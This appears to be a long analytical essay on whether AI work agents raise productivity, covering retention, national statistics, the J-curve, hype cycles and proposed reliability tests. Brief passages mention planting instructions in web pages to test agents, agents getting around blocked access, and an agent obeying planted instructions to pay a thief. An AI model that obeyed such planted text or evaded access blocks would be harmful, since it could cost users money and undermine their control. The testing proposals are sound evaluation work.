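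No company seems to have published the share of people who still use its work agent six months after trying it. TechDefused's *AI agents are becoming thinking partners at work* cites an earlier Perplexity study in which people who used an agent for productivity and learning were the most likely to keep using it, but the article gives no rates. The growth of Codex doesn't show how many people kept using it, because a product can go from one million to five million weekly users in five months while losing many of its earlier users.

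Companies have little reason to publicise projects they abandon. In a February speech, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (2026), cited a McKinsey finding that most businesses using AI were still experimenting or running pilots. He said that some had abandoned their trials, but not how many. Without knowing how many projects companies started and why they abandoned some, it is impossible to say whether agents fail more often than other new software.

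### Where saved time goes

An agent can save a worker an hour on a task without increasing the firm's output. The worker may spend that hour checking the agent's work, as workers who delegated whole tasks did in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study.

Time saved on one step can also be lost waiting for the next. Suppose a software feature takes three days to write and seven days to review, test and release. An agent that writes the code ten times as fast cuts the total from ten days to 7.3, a saving of 27%. If the reviewers were already busy, the extra code may only make their queue longer. Johnston and colleagues cite research by Mert Demirer and co-authors, who found that large gains in writing code led to smaller gains in finished software because people still had to do the later steps. Demirer's group also found that AI helps most when it can do several consecutive steps without a person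 having to take over between them, which favours agents over chatbots.

People may also use the time agents save to produce things nobody needs. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) notes that earlier workplace software encouraged people to create huge numbers of files and messages, and that OpenAI now promotes Codex as a way to make sense of them. Agents can also produce more files and messages. If a manager saves two hours and uses them to send 30 colleagues an extra report, and each colleague reads it for five minutes, they spend two and a half hours on it in total. Unless the report helps the firm sell more or work fewer hours, the firm's measured productivity falls.

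### US productivity

US workers produced 2.4% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), published on 8 December. The headline figure of 4.9% is annualised, meaning it is how much productivity would grow in a year at the third quarter's pace. The actual rise over the three months was about 1.2%. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the annualised rate for the second quarter was only 2.1%.

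The government first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%, then raised the figure, mainly because it had underestimated how fast the economy was growing. The revision also raised growth over the whole year by 0.3 percentage points from the figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Acemoglu estimates that AI adds less than 0.1 points a year. If he is right, the effect is smaller than an ordinary data revision and would not be visible in the national total.

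Some evidence suggests that AI deserves credit for part of the growth. Output is rising quickly while employers add few workers, only 63,000 a month in the third quarter, as one would expect if each worker were getting more done. Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), although they also have an interest in impressing those investors. Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, said in July that AI had perhaps added a total of 0.5 percentage points since 2019. He expected productivity growth to settle at about 2.5% a year, well below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

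The main argument against crediting AI with the recent improvement in productivity is its timing. Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics put average productivity growth at 2.2% a year for the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019. The latest annual figure is barely higher, and for half of the cycle ChatGPT did not exist or had only just appeared. Carollo and colleagues still think large gains are likely later.

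Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, made a different objection in 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, the Chinese news report that also quotes Furman. Output per hour can rise just because firms buy more equipment for each worker. Mihov calculated that total factor productivity, which excludes this effect, had not driven the growth of 2024 and 2025 and had fallen in early 2026. He spoke before the strong third quarter, so his figure for 2026 needs updating. His point matters more than usual now because technology companies are spending so much on data centres, which adds to economic output whether or not anyone uses the AI to work faster.

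Too few people use work agents so far to have moved these figures much. If all ten million users of Codex and ChatGPT Work in July had been among the roughly 160 million people who work in the US, and each had produced 3% more, like the clerk who saves 72 minutes a week, national productivity would have risen by 0.19%. If each had produced 20% more, it would have risen by 1.25%, which would be hard to miss. The real effect was probably nearer the lower figure because many of the users live outside the US, though including Claude's users and programmers' above-average output would raise the estimate.

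### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, gives a reason to expect a delay in measured productivity gains. To benefit from a major new technology, a firm has to train people, rewrite its procedures and reorganise jobs. National statistics count the hours employees spend on this but mostly don't count the improved procedures as output. As the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* explains, measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, forming a J-shaped curve.

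Suppose a firm of 100 people produces 100 units a year. It assigns five people to spend a year redesigning its work around agents, and the redesign then makes everyone 8% more productive.

| | Units produced | Value of the redesign, in units | Measured change in productivity | Change if statistics counted the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | | |
| Year of the redesign | 95 | 5 | −5% | 0% |
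| Year after | 108 | 0 | +13.7% | +8% |

The statistics understate the firm's performance in the first year and overstate its improvement in the second. Furman thinks companies are now at different points on this curve: most have hardly started, some are paying people to work out how to use AI and have gained little from it, and perhaps 10% have already made large gains.

People could use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing result, because a firm wasting money on agents looks just like one investing in them. It can be tested once firms have had time to finish reorganising, when those that started early should pull ahead of similar firms that didn't. In a speech reprinted by World Commerce Review as *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, Barr said that researchers had seen this pattern in manufacturing, where firms lost productivity after adopting a technology and those that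 persisted gained more later. Nobody seems to have shown it yet for work agents, which most firms have had for less than a year.

The delay may also be shorter this time. Johnston and colleagues argue that firms can try new ways of working with agents far more cheaply than factory owners could rearrange their plants around electric motors. A team can change its instructions to an agent in an afternoon and change them back the next day. Retraining an accounts department or deciding who is responsible for an agent's mistakes takes longer, and may take about as long as it did with earlier software.

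## What separates a lasting capability from a demonstration

The productivity J-curve predicts that output will dip before it rises. The better-known "hype cycle" of the research firm Gartner predicts a similar dip and recovery in enthusiasm. The evidence for the hype cycle is too weak to show that the closures of web agents in 2025 and 2026 were a normal stage on the way to wide use, so it is safer to judge each product by what it has measurably done.

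### Whether history supports a hype cycle

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the hype cycle curve in 1995. After an initial trigger, expectations of a new technology climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and recover more gradually to a plateau of ordinary productive use. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) explain that the hype cycle combines a bell-shaped curve for excitement with an S-shaped curve for the technology itself, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

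Studies disagree about whether real technologies follow the hype cycle. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 analysis of 151 emerging technologies, most of which went through all five stages before they reached wide acceptance. But Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, found inconsistencies when they looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases. van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that hype patterns vary widely. According to *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014), researchers had hardly verified the curve, despite its popularity with companies.

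It isn't clear what the curve measures. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) points out that the vertical axis can stand for expectations or for visibility, and that researchers have used patents, news coverage and web searches to measure it. Expectations and visibility can move in opposite directions. Clippy was highly visible in 2001, when millions of people visited a website mocking it, but by then nobody expected much from it.

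Pollock and Williams argue in their book *After Hype* (2026) that hype has become an organised part of the digital economy. Gartner's hype cycle chart is an example. Its analysts argue about where to put each technology, and one told researchers that they never move a technology backwards because that would mean admitting a mistake, though they did move two AI technologies backwards in 2024. If a technology can only move forward or disappear from the chart, it will appear to follow the curve, so a study that relied on Gartner's placements would partly be testing how its analysts place technologies.

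The venture capitalist Michael Mullany went through 20 years of these charts. *Worth Reading* (2020), a blog post that lists his conclusions, reports that many technologies died and that some major ones were becoming mainstream before anyone noticed. Excitement about new technologies often rises and falls, but a technology that has disappointed people may never recover.

Software agents have been through more than one cycle of hype and disappointment. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a 1996 article in which Hyacinth Nwana warned that organisations that didn't invest in agents might be "committing commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, Nwana criticised others' wild speculation about them. Neural networks also disappointed several times before their breakthrough in the 2010s. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen sensibly conclude that the earlier disappointments with agents prove nothing about the next attempt.

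### The trouble with choosing failures

A list of famous failures can't show which features of a product predict failure, even though Clippy's well-known failure makes it a tempting comparison.

Suppose companies promote 100 office products, of which 30 last, and exaggerate their claims for 27 of the 30 successes and 63 of the 70 failures. Exaggeration doesn't predict failure here, because 27 of the 90 products with exaggerated claims last, or 30%, the same rate as for the other ten. But someone who studied only the failures would find exaggeration in 90% of them and might mistake it for a warning sign. A fair study would follow every product that companies promoted in a given year, such as 1997. Nobody seems to have done this for software assistants.

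Famous failures may not be typical. People remember Clippy because it was funny. Analysts expected the software agents of the 1990s to become a market worth billions of dollars, but when Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected more than a dozen illustrated histories of AI, they found that none showed those agents as a boom.

In 2000, speech recognition could easily have been listed as a failure alongside Clippy, and the mistake would not have been clear for another decade or so. The opening of Mullany's *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016) describes it as a technology that looked almost ready on Gartner's first chart, in 1995, but took decades longer to mature. Apple put Siri on the iPhone 16 years after that chart, and by 2017 Google's software got fewer than one English word in twenty wrong.

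Internet telephony recovered too. Fenn (2002) wrote in *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle* that it was coming into real use after a long time in the trough.

Good speech recognition did not change daily life the way Apple and Amazon had promised, since people used Siri and Alexa mainly for small requests. Computer-using agents could likewise become excellent at operating software without saving people much time, so a test of their accuracy isn't enough.

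### Six tests

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms set minimum acceptable results before testing and report each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. Both rules would help here, because a large time saving could otherwise hide a security problem. Each test below includes a measurement that would satisfy it.

1. **Success on tasks the developer did not choose.** An employer picks 200 tasks at random from its own recent work, and the people who need the results count how many they would accept without changes.
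2. **Success on repeated runs.** The agent does each task five times, with small changes in the wording, and the tester reports the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded.
3. **Savings after checking and failures.** Workers delegate some tasks and do others by hand, with the choice left to chance. The recorded time includes instructions, checking, repairs and any errors that turn up later.
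4. **Voluntary use after the novelty has passed.** The maker reports how many of the people who first used the agent in a given month still use it six months later, counting only people who are free to stop.
5. **Tolerance of changed screens, hostile content and refused access.** The tester rearranges the screens, plants instructions in web pages and blocks some sites. The results include the drop in completed tasks, how often the planted instructions worked, and whether the agent reported a block or tried to get around it.
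6. **Higher output than in a comparison group.** An employer gives the agent to some teams, chosen by chance, and compares their accepted work per hour with that of the other teams for at least six months.

Sample size matters in the first test. If an agent succeeds on 18 tasks out of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If it succeeds on 180 out of 200, the range is 85% to 93%.

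*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) is a good example of what a trial can show without a random sample. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship with early access to Anthropic's model, told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business, because he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them good value. Stopping was responsible, but it means the trial showed only that the model could plan a business.

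The fourth test requires data on retention rather than total users, because a product that a million new people try every month and abandon after two months would still have a steady two million users.

The last test should compare teams because some of the extra work an agent creates falls on colleagues, who may have to read longer reports or correct mistakes. The other tests are still needed after a good result, because six months may be too short for a rare disaster to happen, such as an agent following planted instructions and paying a thief.

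### Success every time

Suppose an agent prepares a weekly report and gets it right 90% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that it gets five reports in a row right is:

**0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59%**

To have a 90% chance of five correct reports, it would have to succeed about 98% of the time on each.

Repeated runs of the same task are often not independent. One agent might have a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while another always succeeds on nine kinds of task and always fails on the tenth. Both score 90% on an ordinary benchmark. But if each tries every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on about 59% of tasks and the second on 90%. The second is also much easier to work with, because its user can learn which kind of task to do without it.

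Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a formula. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, then:

**consistency on that task = (2p − 1)²**

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64 for consistency over many runs. An agent that either always succeeds or always fails on each task scores 1, even if it fails them all, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

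Researchers at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks and ran each task five times. One benchmark has research tasks that involve web pages and files, and the other has customer service requests such as refunds. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. Bigger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

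Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. Most models handled both well, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. That is a problem for an office, where two clerks will rarely phrase a request the same way. The study did not include hostile content or redesigned screens.

The researchers conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable for unsupervised work. This distinction is reasonable and helps explain why programmers, who review and test what their agents write, adopted them first. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had argued in 2025 that adoption would be slow. The customer service test also had only 26 tasks, because the researchers excluded those with known errors.

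A model's average score can be stable even when its individual results are not. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), overall scores from different runs agreed almost perfectly, but only 79% of the individual tests received the same verdict in all three runs. The average is good enough for ranking models, but an employer using an agent to pay an invoice needs that particular run to succeed.

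In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to get every variant right on all four tries, these five passed an average of 86% of the groups. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%.

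If each of those 16 tries had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would pass only 61% of the groups. The leading models did better because their failures clustered. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time. But failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the other three, so users can't safely assume an agent will handle a screen just because it has handled three similar ones.

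About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and more reasoning did little to fix these. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, the share of groups it passed rose by 42 percentage points in mathematics but by only three in vision. This is a bad sign for agents that work from screenshots. Most errors in Artificial Analysis's browser tests also came from misreading a value on the screen.

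The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. It doesn't test agents directly, because it consists of single questions without tools. It also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people. Individual people, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, but nobody asked them to answer each one four times. If their mistakes were random, they would pass only 21% of the groups.

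The exam results suggest that reliability is now improving faster than it was in the Princeton study. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, passed 49.7% of the groups, and Fable 5.2, released in November, passed 73.7%. Only about two percentage points of the rise came from refusing fewer questions.

### The tests applied

"Missing" in this table means that nobody seems to have published a suitable measurement.

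| Product | Tasks the maker did not choose | Repeated runs | Savings after checking and failures | Lasting voluntary use | Changed screens, attacks and refusals | Output against a comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clippy | Could not do tasks itself | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Voice assistants | Only prepared requests | Missing | Missing | Yes, for small requests | Missing | Missing |
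| RPA | Only scripted tasks | Good while screens stay the same | Yes at O2, but the amount is doubtful | Employers renew; workers have no choice | Poor with changed screens | Missing |
| Web agents | Partly: Operator completed 61% of one set | Missing | Missing | Poor: ChatGPT agent reportedly lost over 75% of its weekly users | Poor: some attacks succeed, and Amazon refuses access | Missing |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Mixed: good summaries, inaccurate slides | Missing | Less time on email, but later errors not counted | Yes, for about 37% of licence holders | Missing | No clear rise in documents completed |
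| Work agents of 2026 | Partly: none met Epoch AI's standard for staff | Missing | Estimated, not measured | Missing | Missing | Missing for general office work |

More than half of the cells are marked "missing", and no product passes every test. RPA has the strongest evidence of reliable work, but only on tasks scripted in advance. Only Copilot has a result from a study with a proper comparison group.

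Missing results don't show that the agents fail, but companies could easily supply some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic must know how many people still use their work agents after six months, and companies usually advertise good retention. Their silence is therefore a weak sign that the numbers are disappointing, although the companies may just want to keep them from competitors. A company that has run a benchmark once could also easily run it four more times.

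Comparing the output of teams with and without agents is harder because agents change so quickly. A six-month trial that started with Fable 5.1 would have been testing an outdated model after about ten weeks. Employers could instead let the teams with agents upgrade whenever a new model comes out, while the other teams work without agents. The trial would then measure the value of an up-to-date agent, which is what employers are deciding whether to buy.

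### How agents resemble Clippy, and how they differ

Companies promote agents much as they promoted earlier assistants. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as predicting in December 2024 that business applications would probably "all collapse" in the era of agents. That prediction is about as sweeping as Nwana's 1996 warning. Microsoft put Clippy into Office and now bundles Copilot with security software, while Google put its web agent into Chrome. Demonstrations are also still selective. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with a staged video, and Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to make "the most impressive thing" he could share with his readers.

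Plans to adopt agents also far exceed their current use. Gartner (2026), which sells advice on adopting AI agents, reports that only 17% of organisations have deployed them, while more than 60% expect to within two years. This gap is a good reason not to treat companies' plans as evidence of what agents can do.

Agents can nevertheless do very different things from earlier assistants. Clippy could only point to a command, Siri and Alexa for years needed an engineer to prepare each kind of request, and RPA needs a script. Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a small USB keyboard with lights, a knob and a joystick, and asked for a game console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. The model learned how to operate the lights, knob and joystick from the code of the keyboard's two control apps, and produced six games on its first attempt. No earlier assistant could have done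 this even in a staged demonstration. This success shows that the model isn't limited to tasks somebody prepared, though a single case can't show how often it would succeed.

Agents have also improved rapidly on tests that outsiders can inspect. The share of freelance projects that the best agent completed to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to about 16% in nine months. Clippy has no similar record, and a better version would still have interrupted people. Rapid progress doesn't guarantee that agents will become reliable enough to work alone, but it means that an employer who rejected one in June may get a different result by repeating the same 200 tasks, with the same pass mark, in December.

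Many people also choose agents and pay for them, whereas Clippy came with Office. This is the most encouraging difference, but the evidence is mixed. Programmers, whose work is unusually easy to test, account for much of the paid use. A subscription also doesn't show that someone uses the agent. Everyone who stopped using ChatGPT agent had it through a paid plan, and many probably kept paying because they liked the chatbot.
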